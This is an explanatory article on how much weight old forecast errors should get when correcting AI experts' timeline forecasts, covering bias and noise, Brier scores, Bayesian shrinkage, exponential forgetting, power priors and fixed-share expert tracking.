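# When forecasters' biases change: how much old track records should count in correcting AI experts

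## Forecast errors, bias and the record that reveals them

Recalibration means adjusting a new forecast to account for the same forecaster's past errors. Meteorologists, medical statisticians and companies that forecast demand all do some version of it. If an expert has repeatedly predicted events two years too late, people who use the expert's next forecast can move the date earlier. How much earlier depends on how many past errors there are, how widely they vary, and whether the expert still has the bias that produced them.

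That last condition is the hard one to meet with forecasts about artificial intelligence. Suppose an analyst has a dozen AI experts' estimates of the year in which AI systems will be able to do some job, along with each expert's earlier forecasts and their outcomes. Some of those earlier forecasts date from before November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. The experts who made them were looking at a different technology, and a few have since changed their minds about how fast AI is advancing. To decide how far to shift the next estimate, the analyst must decide how much the old errors should count.

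### Error, bias and noise

A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. If an expert predicts that the best AI system will score 50% on a test and it scores 62%, the error is +12 points. A positive error always means that progress was faster, or a quantity higher, than forecast. An error doesn't imply that the forecaster is to blame. *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, defines an error as the unpredictable part of an observation. That definition doesn't quite fit recalibration, which only works if some of the error is predictable.

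Bias is the predictable part, the part of a forecaster's error that repeats from one forecast to the next. Noise is the part that does not repeat. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, illustrate the difference with a coin game. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads, which is 0.25. A forecaster who wrongly thinks that the coin lands heads 60% of the time answers 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 in every round, and that is bias. Another forecaster hears the result of an unrelated toss, takes it for one of the two that matter, and answers 0 or 0.5 accordingly. Those answers average 0.25, so they contain no bias, but they swing about for no good reason and nobody can say which way the next one will miss. (Satopää and colleagues count a bias as positive when the forecast is too high. On the scale of outcome minus forecast, the first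 forecaster's bias is −0.11.)

A single miss could come from either source, and Satopää and colleagues think it difficult, arguably impossible, to separate the two using only one event. Analysts therefore want a record of many events, which makes the separation possible.

Satopää and colleagues fitted their model to a four-year forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored. They found that training, teamwork and the tracking of talent had improved forecasts mostly by reducing noise, and that even the training meant to remove bias worked mainly that way. This limits what recalibration can achieve, because an analyst can subtract a bias but can't remove the noise in a single expert's next answer. To tell bias from noise at all, the researchers also had to assume that forecasters are unaware of their own bias, since anyone aware of it would correct it before answering.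 That assumption may not hold for AI experts, who can read their own track records. An expert who missed badly in 2021 may already have adjusted, in which case an analyst who corrects for the 2021 error would be correcting it a second time.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A single outcome cannot show whether a probability forecast was right or wrong. In *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978) give the example of a meteorologist who forecasts a 2/3 probability of rain. The meteorologist is calibrated if it rains on about 2/3 of the days given that forecast. If it rains on only half of them, the forecasts are still informative, and a listener need only read this meteorologist's 2/3 as 1/2.

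Calibration is a separate skill from ranking cases by likelihood. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two formulas for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which researchers checked on two million patients in the United Kingdom. Both ranked the patients about equally well, but one overestimated the risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, the well-calibrated formula would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the one that overestimated risk would select 206. Similarly, an AI expert may be good at predicting the order of milestones but be years off on the dates of all of them.

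The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones. His ten sample forecasts scored 0.19 (0.095 on the modern scale). It rained on three of the ten occasions, and forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42 (0.21 on the modern scale).

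The Brier score doesn't show the direction of errors. It mixes bias with noise, and an expert who always expects too much can have the same score as one who always expects too little. An analyst needs signed errors to correct a forecast, and can then use the Brier score to check whether the correction helped. Brier looked at both. In a longer series of 85 rain forecasts, he found that rain was more frequent when the forecaster gave it a higher probability, but that it fell no more than half the time even when the stated probability was 80% or higher. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale.

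### Three scales for measuring error

The plain difference works for quantities such as test scores, but it fails for probabilities near 0 or 1. The meteorologist's forecasts above were too high by 1/6, and subtracting 1/6 from a forecast of 10% gives a negative probability.

The remedy is to work in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability. A probability of 1/2 has log odds of 0, and 2/3 has log odds of ln 2, about 0.69. Lindley and colleagues preferred this scale for two reasons. Log odds run from minus to plus infinity, so the normal distribution (the bell curve) can describe them. People also judge probabilities near 0 or 1 more finely, in absolute terms, than those near 1/2, so the size of a typical error varies less in log odds. On this scale the meteorologist's bias is −0.69, which halves the odds. A forecast of 90% becomes 82%, and one of 10% becomes about 5%.

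There is a catch, which is that an outcome of 0 or 1 has infinite log odds, and so one yes-or-no event yields no usable error. Statisticians estimate the shift from a batch of forecasts instead. They fit the line

logit Pr(y = 1) = α + β logit(p),

where logit means log odds, p is the stated probability and y the outcome. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* gives the standard reading: α above 0 means that events happened more often than forecast, and β below 1 commonly goes with overconfidence. With β held at 1, α is simply the bias in log odds, and its sign agrees with outcome minus forecast. (For AI questions the analyst must first word every question so that "yes" stands for faster progress.) The fit needs data. For a full curve of stated against observed frequencies, Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of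 200 cases with the event and 200 without, and for small samples they would settle for α and β alone. A single AI expert's record is usually much shorter than that.

Errors in predicting when something will happen should be measured as ratios. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018), a paper on predicting how long patients will live, gives an example in which two forecasts are each off by three months. One patient was forecast to live 120 months and lived 117, while the other was forecast to live 1 month and lived 4. Most people would call the first forecast excellent and the second poor.

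The log timing error is the natural log of the forecast wait divided by the actual wait, with both counted from the day of the forecast. If an expert expects a milestone in eight years and it comes in four, the error is ln 2, or +0.69. Swapping the two waits gives −0.69. The forecast wait goes on top of the fraction because a shorter wait means faster progress, so a positive error still means "sooner than forecast". To correct the next forecast, the analyst divides its wait by e raised to the power of the bias, so a bias of +0.69 halves the wait.

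Other fields use the same ratio. Tofallis (2021), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, recommends the log of prediction over actual value because the usual percentage error systematically favours methods that predict too low. *Alternatives to accuracy and bias metrics based on percentage errors*, a Los Alamos report on models of the Earth's radiation belts, recommends the median of such log ratios as a measure of bias. Neither measure solves a problem specific to waiting times, which is that only a minimum wait is known for a milestone that has not yet arrived. If an analyst leaves such milestones out, the remaining sample will favour early arrivals, and the experts will look more pessimistic about progress than they were.

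### Estimating a constant bias

Suppose that an expert's bias is a fixed number b. Before seeing any errors, the analyst believes that b is probably near zero and expresses this as a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance s², written b ~ N(0, s²). Each error is the bias plus noise of variance v, so e ~ N(b, v), and the noise in one error is independent of the noise in the next. After n errors with average ē, Bayes' rule gives another normal distribution for b, with

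mean = w ē, where w = n s² / (n s² + v),

variance = s² v / (n s² + v).

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. It is small when the record is short or noisy, and it approaches 1 as the record grows. The analyst therefore always applies only a fraction of the average past error.

Take four log timing errors: +0.9, −0.2, +1.3 and +0.4. Their average is +0.6. Let s² be 0.25 and v be 0.5. Then w = 1/(1 + 0.5) = 2/3, the estimated bias is +0.4, and its variance is 0.083, a standard deviation of 0.29. If the expert now says "ten years", the corrected wait is 10/e^0.4, or 6.7 years. The same average error from a shorter or longer record would give a different shift:

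| Number of errors averaging +0.6 | Weight w | Estimated bias | Standard deviation | Ten years becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | +0.20 | 0.41 | 8.2 years |
| 4 | 0.67 | +0.40 | 0.29 | 6.7 years |
| 16 | 0.89 | +0.53 | 0.17 | 5.9 years |

The corrected date remains very uncertain because b is uncertain and the next error will also contain new noise with variance 0.5. With four past errors, a 95% range for the wait runs from about 1.5 to 30 years.

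The main weakness of this calculation is that it assumes the errors are independent. If one surprising AI system caused an expert's errors on ten questions, those errors are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. If c is the variance of the noise that all the errors share and v is the variance of the remaining noise, the weight becomes s²/(s² + c + v/n). When s² and c are both 0.25, the weight cannot exceed one half, however many questions the analyst adds.

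### Where the idea comes from

Treating an expert's forecast as data, to be interpreted like a reading from an instrument that may be inaccurate, goes back about fifty years. In *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, Morris (1974) offered what he described as the first theory of using experts that was wholly consistent with the Bayesian view of probability. The decision maker writes down what he knows about the expert, then uses the expert's opinion to update his own. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) explains that this requires him to form beliefs in advance about what the experts will report under each possible truth.

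Lindley and colleagues (1979) worked this out for a single probability. In one of their examples, an investigator starts at 50% and regards the expert as equally good at recognising true and false cases. The investigator moves to 75% when the expert says 67%, and to 92% when the expert says 82%. The investigator ends up more confident than the expert, which could not happen under a rule that only discounts the expert's confidence.

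From the 1980s, the statistician Mike West developed the approach further as agent opinion analysis, where an "agent" is any forecaster, human or model. McAlinn and West (2017), in *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Time Series Forecasting*, model each agent's biases in location (forecasts too high or too low) and scale (ranges too wide or too narrow), and allow for agents who tend to err together. *On the Proofs of the Predictive Synthesis Formula* (2024) notes that the papers of the 1980s and 1990s contain no proof of the central formula in its present form, and provides two.

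### Why the date of an error matters

The calculation above uses a single b for the whole record. It gives errors from 2019 the same weight as errors from 2025, so shuffling their dates would not change the result.

An expert might instead have eight errors, four from before ChatGPT that average +0.9 and four from after it that average −0.1. With the same s² and v, the old errors alone would change a forecast of ten years to 5.5, and the new ones alone would change it to 10.7. Pooling all eight gives 7.3 years, which fits neither period. The variance formula doesn't reflect this mismatch, because it depends on the number of errors and not on their values. The standard deviation of the estimated bias falls from 0.29 with four errors to 0.22 with eight, so the analyst becomes more confident in a bias that the expert may never have had.

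Biases change in other fields too. Van Calster and colleagues mention fertility clinics, where doctors began to transfer fewer embryos and freeze more of them. Such changes can make formulas for predicting the success of treatment less accurate. *How Good Is a "Good" Forecast?*, an article for business forecasters, says that biases can arise after a major structural change, but that a good algorithm should detect and correct them before they build up. That is reasonable for a firm that constantly gets new sales figures. But the error in an AI expert's ten-year forecast may not be known for ten years, and by then the expert, the technology and the question may all have changed. Still, old errors are often most of the data an analyst has, and an estimate made without them would be mostly noise.

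There are five main views on what to do with them:

- Keep every error at full weight, on the ground that a forecaster's habits last and a short record has nothing to spare.
- Fade the old errors, by multiplying the weight of each one at every step by a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1.
- Model the bias as a hidden quantity that drifts, and update the estimate of its present value after each new error.
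- Start afresh after a break, meaning a sudden change that gives new errors a different average from the old ones.
- Correct very little and rely on the plain average of the experts' forecasts, which ignores track records altogether and which, as Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, report from fifty years of research, more elaborate schemes have found hard to beat.

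## The case for a constant bias estimated from the whole record

Forecasters do change, and an analyst can admit this and still weight all their errors equally. The argument for doing so starts from how short the record is. Suppose the analyst has m errors from an earlier period and n from a recent one, and the bias moved by an amount d in between. Including the old errors pulls the estimate of the present bias off target by m/(m + n) of d. Leaving them out raises the variance of the estimate from v/(m + n) to v/n, where v is again the variance of the noise in one error. If the analyst uses plain averages, the full record gives the smaller expected squared error whenever

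d² < v(1/m + 1/n).

With v = 0.5 and four errors in each period, dropping the old errors improves the estimate of the current bias only if the bias has moved by more than 0.5. On the log timing scale, that is a 65% change in the ratio of forecast wait to actual wait. If only one error out of nine is recent, the threshold rises to 0.75, and the ratio would have to more than double.

The right-hand side of the inequality is also the variance of the difference between the two periods' averages. A shift at the threshold is therefore one standard error, which an analyst could not tell from luck. A shift of between one and two standard errors is large enough to do harm but usually too small to detect. Economists who test forecasts for bias face the same trade-off. Rossi and Sekhposyan (2014), in *Forecast Rationality Tests in the Presence of Instabilities*, designed a test that looks for bias in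 successive windows of a record. They acknowledge that in small samples it may be less likely than the ordinary full-record test to detect a bias that has not changed, since each window holds fewer forecasts.

### Biases that last

Another argument is psychological: errors come from habits, and habits persist. *Individual Differences in Overconfidence* examines three forms of overconfidence: overestimation (thinking one did better than one did), overplacement (wrongly thinking one did better than others) and overprecision (being too sure one is right). Single measures usually correlate only modestly with each other, but analysed together they gave strong evidence of a common trait that was stable over both short and long periods. Psychologists still dispute this claim, which has better support for overprecision than for the other two forms.

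Overprecision can persist despite years of feedback. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) studied 14,800 forecasts of the one-year return on the S&P 500, an index of US shares, which chief financial officers made over 12 years. The executives' ranges were far too narrow. After a return fell outside their range, executives gave considerably wider ranges, but they held their beliefs too firmly to learn all they could from the miss and remained miscalibrated. Their central forecasts, though, had no systematic bias. This evidence therefore suggests widening an AI expert's ranges, but it gives no reason to move the expert's dates earlier or later.

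The best evidence for a lasting bias in one direction comes from interest rates. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, Eva and Winkler (2023) went through professional forecasters' records quarter by quarter, each time averaging all the errors known by then and adding the average to the next consensus forecast. This cut the mean squared error by 6% for the federal funds rate, the US central bank's policy rate, and by about 30% for the yield on ten-year government bonds. Rates had been falling for decades, and forecasters kept underestimating the fall, so their errors kept the same sign.

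The same correction made forecasts worse for 11 of the 12 macroeconomic variables that Eva and Winkler tested. For one measure of inflation, it raised the squared error by 42%. They think such failures most likely occur because biases change over time, but estimating the bias from recent data alone did little to help. When a bias changes, past errors contain less information about its next value, and no choice of weights can make up for that loss. The failures of a constant bias correction therefore don't by themselves show that another method would have succeeded.

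### A fixed bias and a moving belief

Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series*, included a constant bias in a statistical model of expert forecasts. Their data covered 2,365 forecasters, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and 166 yes-or-no questions about world events between September 2011 and May 2013. One question was whether all 17 eurozone countries would ratify the expansion of the European bailout fund by 1 November 2011. Forecasters could revise their probabilities as often as they liked, and they rated their own expertise on each question from 1 (not at all expert) to 5 (extremely expert).

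The model has two equations. For forecaster i, who belongs to expertise group j, on day t of question k,

Y(i,t,k) = b(j) × X(t,k) + noise,

X(t,k) = γ(k) × X(t−1,k) + shock.

Y is the log odds of the forecaster's stated probability. X is the hidden crowd belief, the log odds that all the information available up to that day would justify. The second equation lets X change from day to day. A γ above 1 pushes X towards certainty as the question nears its end, and the shocks represent news. The estimated variance of the shocks was 0.269 for the bailout question and 0.039 for a question about the level of the Nikkei, the Japanese share index.

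Satopää and colleagues let the hidden belief change daily but give each expertise group a single bias, b, for all 20 months and 166 questions. If b is 1, the group's forecasts match the hidden belief on average. A value above 1 means overconfidence, and a value below 1 means underconfidence. Suppose the available information justifies 80%. A group with a bias of 0.5 will typically say 67%, and a group with a bias of 1.5 will say 89%. If the information justifies 20%, the two groups will say 33% and 11%.

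This bias multiplies the log odds, so it pushes forecasts towards or away from 50% and has no effect at 50%. It cannot represent an expert who leans towards "no" on every question about fast progress. That requires an added term, like the α in the recalibration line. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) gives each expert both an added bias and a calibration coefficient. (Its coefficient uses the opposite scale, with values below 1 for overconfidence.) Estimating both takes more data than estimating one.

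A shortage of data also led Satopää and colleagues to keep the bias simple. Most forecasters gave a single probability per question, which makes an individual's bias very hard to estimate, and the researchers saw no clear way to validate individual estimates. The mathematics required only one group's bias to be constant across questions, but they held each of the five groups' biases constant because top-level self-ratings made up only 2.1% of the total and some questions had hardly any. They assumed a constant bias for practical reasons and did not test whether it held over time.

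### How the estimation works

Forecasts alone don't show how overconfident anyone is, because doubling every bias and halving every hidden belief leaves the model's predicted forecasts unchanged. Satopää and colleagues work around this problem with a two-step procedure they call Sample-And-Calibrate.

The model sets the bias of the middle group to 1 and estimates everything else relative to it. The estimates are averages of draws from Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly draws plausible values for each unknown in turn. Within the sampler, a Kalman filter updates the estimate of the hidden belief after each new forecast, and it can handle days on which few people or none responded.

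The calibration step brings in the outcomes. The researchers divide the log odds of every estimated belief by a single number, chosen to give the best total accuracy score over all the questions and days. They then multiply every bias by the same number. Suppose that the first step puts the belief at 67% and the best divisor is 0.5. Dividing by 0.5 doubles the log odds, so the calibrated belief is 80%, and the middle group has a bias of 0.5.

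To test the method, the researchers split the questions into ten sets. They learned the biases from nine sets and forecast the tenth, repeating this until they had forecast every question. This produced 17,475 daily forecasts. The table gives Brier scores, first averaged over days and then with equal weight for each question.

| Method | Bias correction | Score by day | Score by question |
|---|---|---|---|
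| Moving average of probabilities, weighted by expertise | None | 0.111 | 0.102 |
| Moving average with a curve fitted to the crowd's probability | One for the whole crowd | 0.104 | 0.091 |
| Moving average of log odds | One per expertise group | 0.102 | 0.090 |
| Moving-belief model with every bias set to 1 | None | 0.100 | 0.089 |
| Sample-And-Calibrate | One per expertise group | 0.096 | 0.082 |

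A variant that estimated the beliefs and the scale together scored 0.097 and 0.083, and did best on questions open for 30 days or less. It was overconfident on new questions, which improved its score when the questions were easy.

Sample-And-Calibrate won, but the bias correction accounts for only part of its lead. Most of the improvement over the simplest moving average came from the moving-belief model without the correction. Adding the correction lowered the score a further 4% by day and 8% by question. The test also favors a constant bias more than real forecasting would. The biases for each question came from the other nine sets, which included questions from later dates, so the test does not show that a bias learned in 2011 still held in 2013.

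All five expertise groups were underconfident, but groups that rated themselves more expert were less underconfident. The probability that the group with the highest self-rating was the least underconfident was close to 1. The two groups with the lowest self-ratings were hard to tell apart, which suggests that people are poor at judging how little they know about an unfamiliar topic. Satopää and colleagues explain the pattern by partial information. Someone who knows nothing should say 50%, and someone who learns a little should move only slightly from that.

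This is consistent with the research on overconfident individuals, because the average forecast of people with different information is too close to 50% even when each person is well calibrated. Satopää and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about individuals from group biases. An analyst could reasonably move the average of twelve AI experts further from 50% on this evidence, but doing the same to one expert's forecast might make an overconfident forecast worse.

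### When errors cancel

The main objection to a constant bias is that errors of opposite sign cancel. Suppose an AI expert has eight log timing errors averaging +0.6 from one period and eight averaging −0.6 from the next. The full record averages zero, so the analyst leaves a ten-year forecast at ten years. If the recent bias still holds, the corrected forecast should be about 18 years. Pooling also makes the estimate's standard deviation misleadingly small, as it did with the earlier record of eight errors. Here it is 0.17, so the true bias would be more than three standard deviations from the estimate.

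Rossi and Sekhposyan show that the Federal Reserve's staff underpredicted US inflation in the 1970s, when oil prices repeatedly jumped, and overpredicted it in the 1980s, when the Fed was forcing inflation down. Earlier researchers who applied the standard test for bias to the whole period found none. In *Forecast Bias in Two Dimensions*, Croushore (2012) also found no overall bias in a survey of private forecasters from 1971 onward. Their average error for inflation over the coming year was −0.06 percentage points, not significantly different from zero, although many shorter stretches of the record showed clear bias.

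When a bias reverses, a correction estimated from the full record pushes forecasts the wrong way for a while. A correction learned from the 1970s would have raised inflation forecasts in the early 1980s, when they were already too high. Croushore corrected each inflation forecast with the average of all the errors known at the time, and the typical error (the root of the mean squared error) rose from 0.91 percentage points to 1.18. Using only the last five years of errors gave 1.01, and the last ten years gave 1.09, both better than the full record but worse than no correction. For output growth, the full record did slightly better than the ten-year window, at 1.81 against 1.84, but the uncorrected forecasts had an error of only 1.61.

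Defenders of the full record can answer that an analyst should allow for some change when setting up the model, most simply by assuming more noise. In the example with sixteen errors, the swing between +0.6 and −0.6 adds 0.36 to the variance of a single error, raising v from 0.5 to 0.86. The standard deviation for the next error then rises from 0.73 to 0.95, which comfortably covers errors centred on −0.6. The forecast range is reasonable, but its centre is still wrong. The standard deviation of the bias rises only from 0.17 to 0.21, because the formula still treats the sixteen errors as independent.

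A hierarchical prior does better because it treats each bias as a draw from a wider distribution, so biases can differ while each still helps to estimate the others. Satopää and colleagues suggest this as an extension of their model, in which each forecaster's bias on each question varies around the group's value. An analyst can likewise let the bias of each period vary around a long-run average. If that average is zero and the variance around it is 0.36, the estimate for the recent period becomes −0.51, and the ten-year forecast becomes about 17 years. For a period that has not yet begun, the estimate stays at zero, but its standard deviation is at least 0.6.

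To get this improvement, the analyst has to decide where one period ends and the next begins, and how much biases vary between periods. If the analyst splits an AI expert's record at the release of ChatGPT, there are only two periods, so that variance has to be estimated from a single difference in bias.

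## The case for giving older errors less weight

With forgetting, an error loses weight little by little as it ages, so the analyst does not have to decide where one period ends and the next begins. This suits a forecaster whose bias changes gradually as they read new results and drop old assumptions.

### How exponential forgetting works

The analyst picks a forgetting factor, λ. The newest error has weight 1, the one before it λ, the one before that λ², and so on. The average past error becomes

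(e₁ + λe₂ + λ²e₃ + …) / (1 + λ + λ² + …),

where e₁ is the newest error. There is no need to go back through the record each time. The analyst keeps two running totals, S for the weighted errors and W for the weights, and when a new error e arrives, replaces S with λS + e and W with λW + 1. The average is S/W. In a long record W settles at 1/(1 − λ), and the rule becomes

new average = λ × old average + (1 − λ) × e.

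The average then moves the same fraction of the way towards every new error, 20% of the way if λ is 0.8.

The half-life, ln(0.5)/ln(λ), is the number of steps in which a weight falls by half. The analyst uses the total weight, 1/(1 − λ), in place of the number of errors when shrinking the average towards zero. If each error has noise of variance v, the weighted average has variance v(1 − λ)/(1 + λ), the same as a plain average of (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) errors. For a record of only n errors, this equivalent number is multiplied by (1 − λⁿ)/(1 + λⁿ).

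The last column of the table applies each λ to the expert whose four errors from before ChatGPT average +0.9 and whose four from after it average −0.1. Each error is assumed to equal its period's average, with s² = 0.25 and v = 0.5 as before.

| λ | Half-life in steps | Total weight | Equivalent number of errors, long record | Equivalent number, eight errors | Ten years becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
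| 0.8 | 3.1 | 5 | 9 | 6.4 | 8.8 years |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 20 | 39 | 7.9 | 7.6 years |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 199 | 8.0 | 7.3 years |

A λ of 0.99 gives a forecast of 7.3 years, the same as giving all eight errors full weight, so it makes no difference for a record this short. A λ of 0.8 moves the forecast noticeably towards the 10.7 years that the recent errors alone would give. The loss of information is modest, since the eight weighted errors still provide as much as 6.4 equally weighted ones.

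### Rolling windows

A rolling window is a cruder method, in which the analyst averages the last m errors at full weight and ignores all earlier ones. According to Wang and colleagues, Bates and Granger suggested both rolling windows and exponential discounting in 1969 as ways to set each forecast's weight in a combination.

A nine-error window and exponential weights with λ = 0.8 give averages with the same variance and the same mean error age, four steps. But the window's average can change just because an old error drops out. If the average is +0.3, the newest error is also +0.3, and the error dropping out is +1.3, the average falls by 0.11 even though the newest error matched the old average. Exponential weights avoid this because they reduce each error's influence gradually. However, nine errors after a sudden change, the window contains nothing from before the change, while the exponential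 weights still place 13% of the total on errors from before it.

Wang and colleagues warn that very short windows make the estimates too noisy, and that both windows and discounting perform quite poorly when the relationship between the forecasts has not changed.

### Counting in years, not in outcomes

So far a "step" has meant one more outcome. That works for a company whose sales figures arrive every month, but AI outcomes arrive in bursts. Many forecasting questions close at the end of a year, and a single model release can settle several milestones at once. If ten questions resolve in one week and λ is 0.8, an error from the week before drops to 11% of its previous weight, though the expert's bias has had no time to change. If two years then pass without an outcome, the weights don't change at all.

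Setting the weights by calendar time is better. With a half-life of h years, an error that is a years old has weight 0.5^(a/h). If h is 2, a one-year-old error keeps 71% of its weight and a four-year-old error keeps 25%. The running totals still work if, before each update, the analyst multiplies both by 0.5^(g/h), where g is the number of years since the last update.

When older errors count for less, the correction shrinks towards zero during a long gap without new outcomes. For example, four fresh errors that average +0.6 have a total weight of 4, which gives an estimated bias of +0.4 and corrects a ten-year forecast to 6.7 years. After two years with no new outcomes, the average is still +0.6, but the total weight has fallen to 2, so the estimated bias is +0.3 and the ten-year forecast becomes 7.4 years.

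Analysts should measure an error's age from the day of the forecast, because that is when the expert had the bias. A forecast made in 2016 and settled in 2026 is evidence of the expert's bias in 2016. If an error's weight halves every two years, a ten-year forecast has 3% of its original weight on the day its outcome arrives. An analyst who discounts old errors this quickly will learn almost entirely from short-range forecasts, even when correcting long-range ones.

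### Power priors

Medical statisticians face the same question when they want to use an old clinical trial to help interpret a new one. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, proposed raising the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1. (The likelihood is the probability of the data under each possible value of the unknown quantity.) If θ is that quantity and D₀ the old data, the prior for the new study is

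π(θ | D₀, a₀) ∝ L(θ | D₀)^a₀ × π₀(θ),

where L is the likelihood and π₀ is whatever the analyst believed before either study. A power of 0 discards the old data, and a power of 1 treats them like new data.

For normally distributed errors, raising an error's likelihood to the power a is the same as multiplying its weight in the average by a, or treating its noise variance as v/a. Exponential forgetting is therefore a power prior in which each error has its own power: 1 for the newest, λ for the one before it, then λ² and so on. This is why the total weight W can replace n in the shrinkage formula.

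Ibrahim and Chen tried the method on a trial of the drug zidovudine (AZT) in 183 patients with hereditary clotting disorders, using an earlier trial with 823 participants as the old data. They put a prior on the power and varied that prior. When the average power was 0.02, the estimated effect of treatment on the log odds of death or disease progression was −0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.82 to 0.57. When it was 0.53, the estimate was −0.36 and the interval ran from −0.72 to −0.01, just excluding zero. The evidence that the drug worked therefore depended on how much weight the earlier trial received. Ibrahim and Chen recommend repeating the analysis with small and large weights on the old data instead of relying on a single setting. An analyst correcting AI forecasts can do the same by trying a few half-lives.

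A power prior can also give each old data set its own power. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) describes later versions that estimate these powers from how well each old data set agrees with the current one. An AI expert's forecasts from 2016, 2019 and 2022 could each have a separate power, and the oldest forecasts would not necessarily have the lowest.

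### Why partial weight can beat all or nothing

Until recently no formula gave the best power. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derived one from the size of the old data set and the difference between the old and new populations. The criterion is how well the model predicts the new data, measured by the logarithm of the probability it gave them. When the unknown is a single bias, m is the number of old errors and d is the amount by which the bias has moved, the formula reduces to

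a = v / (v + m d²).

In this simple case the same power also minimises the expected squared error of the estimated bias. In the earlier example of four old and four new errors, with v = 0.5 and a shift of 0.5, keeping the old errors and dropping them both give an expected squared error of 0.125. The best power, one third, gives 0.094, a quarter less. Doubling or halving that power still keeps the expected squared error below 0.106. Reznik likewise finds that, in general, the error changes little near the best power, so an analyst needs to know only roughly how far the bias has moved.

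The formula also implies that old errors, however many there are, are together worth at most v/d² new ones. For the expert whose average error moved from +0.9 to −0.1, if we treat that difference as the true shift, four old errors are worth slightly less than half a new one, and a thousand would be worth only half. A large archive of pre-ChatGPT forecasts could therefore be almost useless if the bias has changed enough.

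Reznik found that giving all the old data less weight works better than keeping some at full weight and discarding the rest, because even the discarded observations would have helped to average out noise. This is an argument against rolling windows only if all the old errors are equally out of date. If the bias has been moving steadily, the errors inside the window are more relevant than those outside it.

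Another of Reznik's results is an argument against exponential forgetting. Once the old data have the right power, reducing it further over time doesn't help, because new observations already dilute the old ones. This result assumes that the bias changed once and then stayed constant. Exponential forgetting makes sense only if the bias keeps changing.

All of this depends on d, which nobody knows. *From priors to performance* (2026) explains that *normalized* power priors put a prior on the power and update it with the data. Reznik cites proofs of what happens as data accumulate. If the old and new data differ at all, the estimated power goes to zero, which is correct because even a tiny power on a huge data set carries a useful amount of information. If they don't differ, the power still doesn't reach one, so some good data is wasted. Neither result helps much with four errors in each period,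 because the shift in the example is no larger than one standard error.

### Forgetting in online learning

Computer scientists study a related problem called prediction with expert advice. A program combines forecasts from several experts, sees the outcome, and adjusts the experts' weights before the next round. The weights determine how much the program trusts each expert and don't correct anyone's bias, but setting them raises the same question of how long a bad record should count.

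Berrisch and Ziel (2021), in *CRPS Learning*, work with forecasts that give a whole probability distribution. They score them with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast's cumulative probabilities and the outcome, so lower is better. Their algorithm tracks each expert's regret, the total loss of the combined forecast minus the total loss of that expert. An expert with high regret has beaten the combination and gains weight. To forget, the algorithm multiplies the old regret by λ before adding the latest round:

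regret now = λ × regret before + (combined loss − expert's loss).

(Berrisch and Ziel write 1 − ξ for λ, so their ξ of zero means no forgetting.)

They tested this in a simulation where the true average moved slowly between two experts whose forecasts never changed, one centred on −1 and the other on 3. Over 1,000 runs, forgetting lowered the average score from 0.2953 to 0.2930 for the best version of the algorithm, and from 0.2956 to 0.2943 for a version without smoothing. Both gains are below 1%, in an experiment they designed to have changing weights.

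Forgetting also has a theoretical drawback. Without it, many of these algorithms have an average loss that provably approaches the best expert's as the rounds go on. With exponential forgetting the proof fails, because the weights fall so fast that the algorithm always relies on a limited number of recent rounds and the noise never averages out. Berrisch and Ziel note that weights that fall more slowly, as a power of age, can preserve the guarantee. But a guarantee about the distant future matters little for AI experts with eight or ten outcomes each, and matching the best single expert is worth less when the best expert keeps changing.

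### Fixed share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, replaced that promise with a more suitable one. They divided the sequence of rounds into segments, each with its own best expert, and asked how close an algorithm could come to someone who knew the segments and the best expert in each. Their fixed-share algorithm does two things in every round. It first reduces each expert's weight according to that expert's latest loss. Then every expert gives up a fraction α of its weight, which the others share. With K experts, *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) gives the sharing rule as

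new weight of i = (1 − α) × weight of i + α/(K − 1) × total weight of the others.

Sharing stops any expert's weight from falling close to zero. Suppose one of two experts has done so badly that its weight is one in a million. It then starts to outperform the other, and each round multiplies its relative odds by 2.7. It needs 14 rounds to overtake without sharing, but only three with α = 0.05, because sharing would have kept its weight from falling below 5%.

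The algorithm's extra loss compared with the ideal sequence of experts grows at most in proportion to k log n + k log(ℓ/k), where n is the number of experts, ℓ the number of rounds and k the number of switches. Each switch in effect adds loss for not knowing which expert will take over (the first term) and for not knowing when (the second), while long stable stretches add little.

The parameter α plays much the same role as λ. According to *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013), fixed share with α = 0 is ordinary Bayesian averaging, which gives old errors full weight, and with α = 1 it is a mixture with fixed weights, which ignores track records. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms* shows how to tune α automatically, with an additional loss equal to that of estimating a coin's bias from its tosses.

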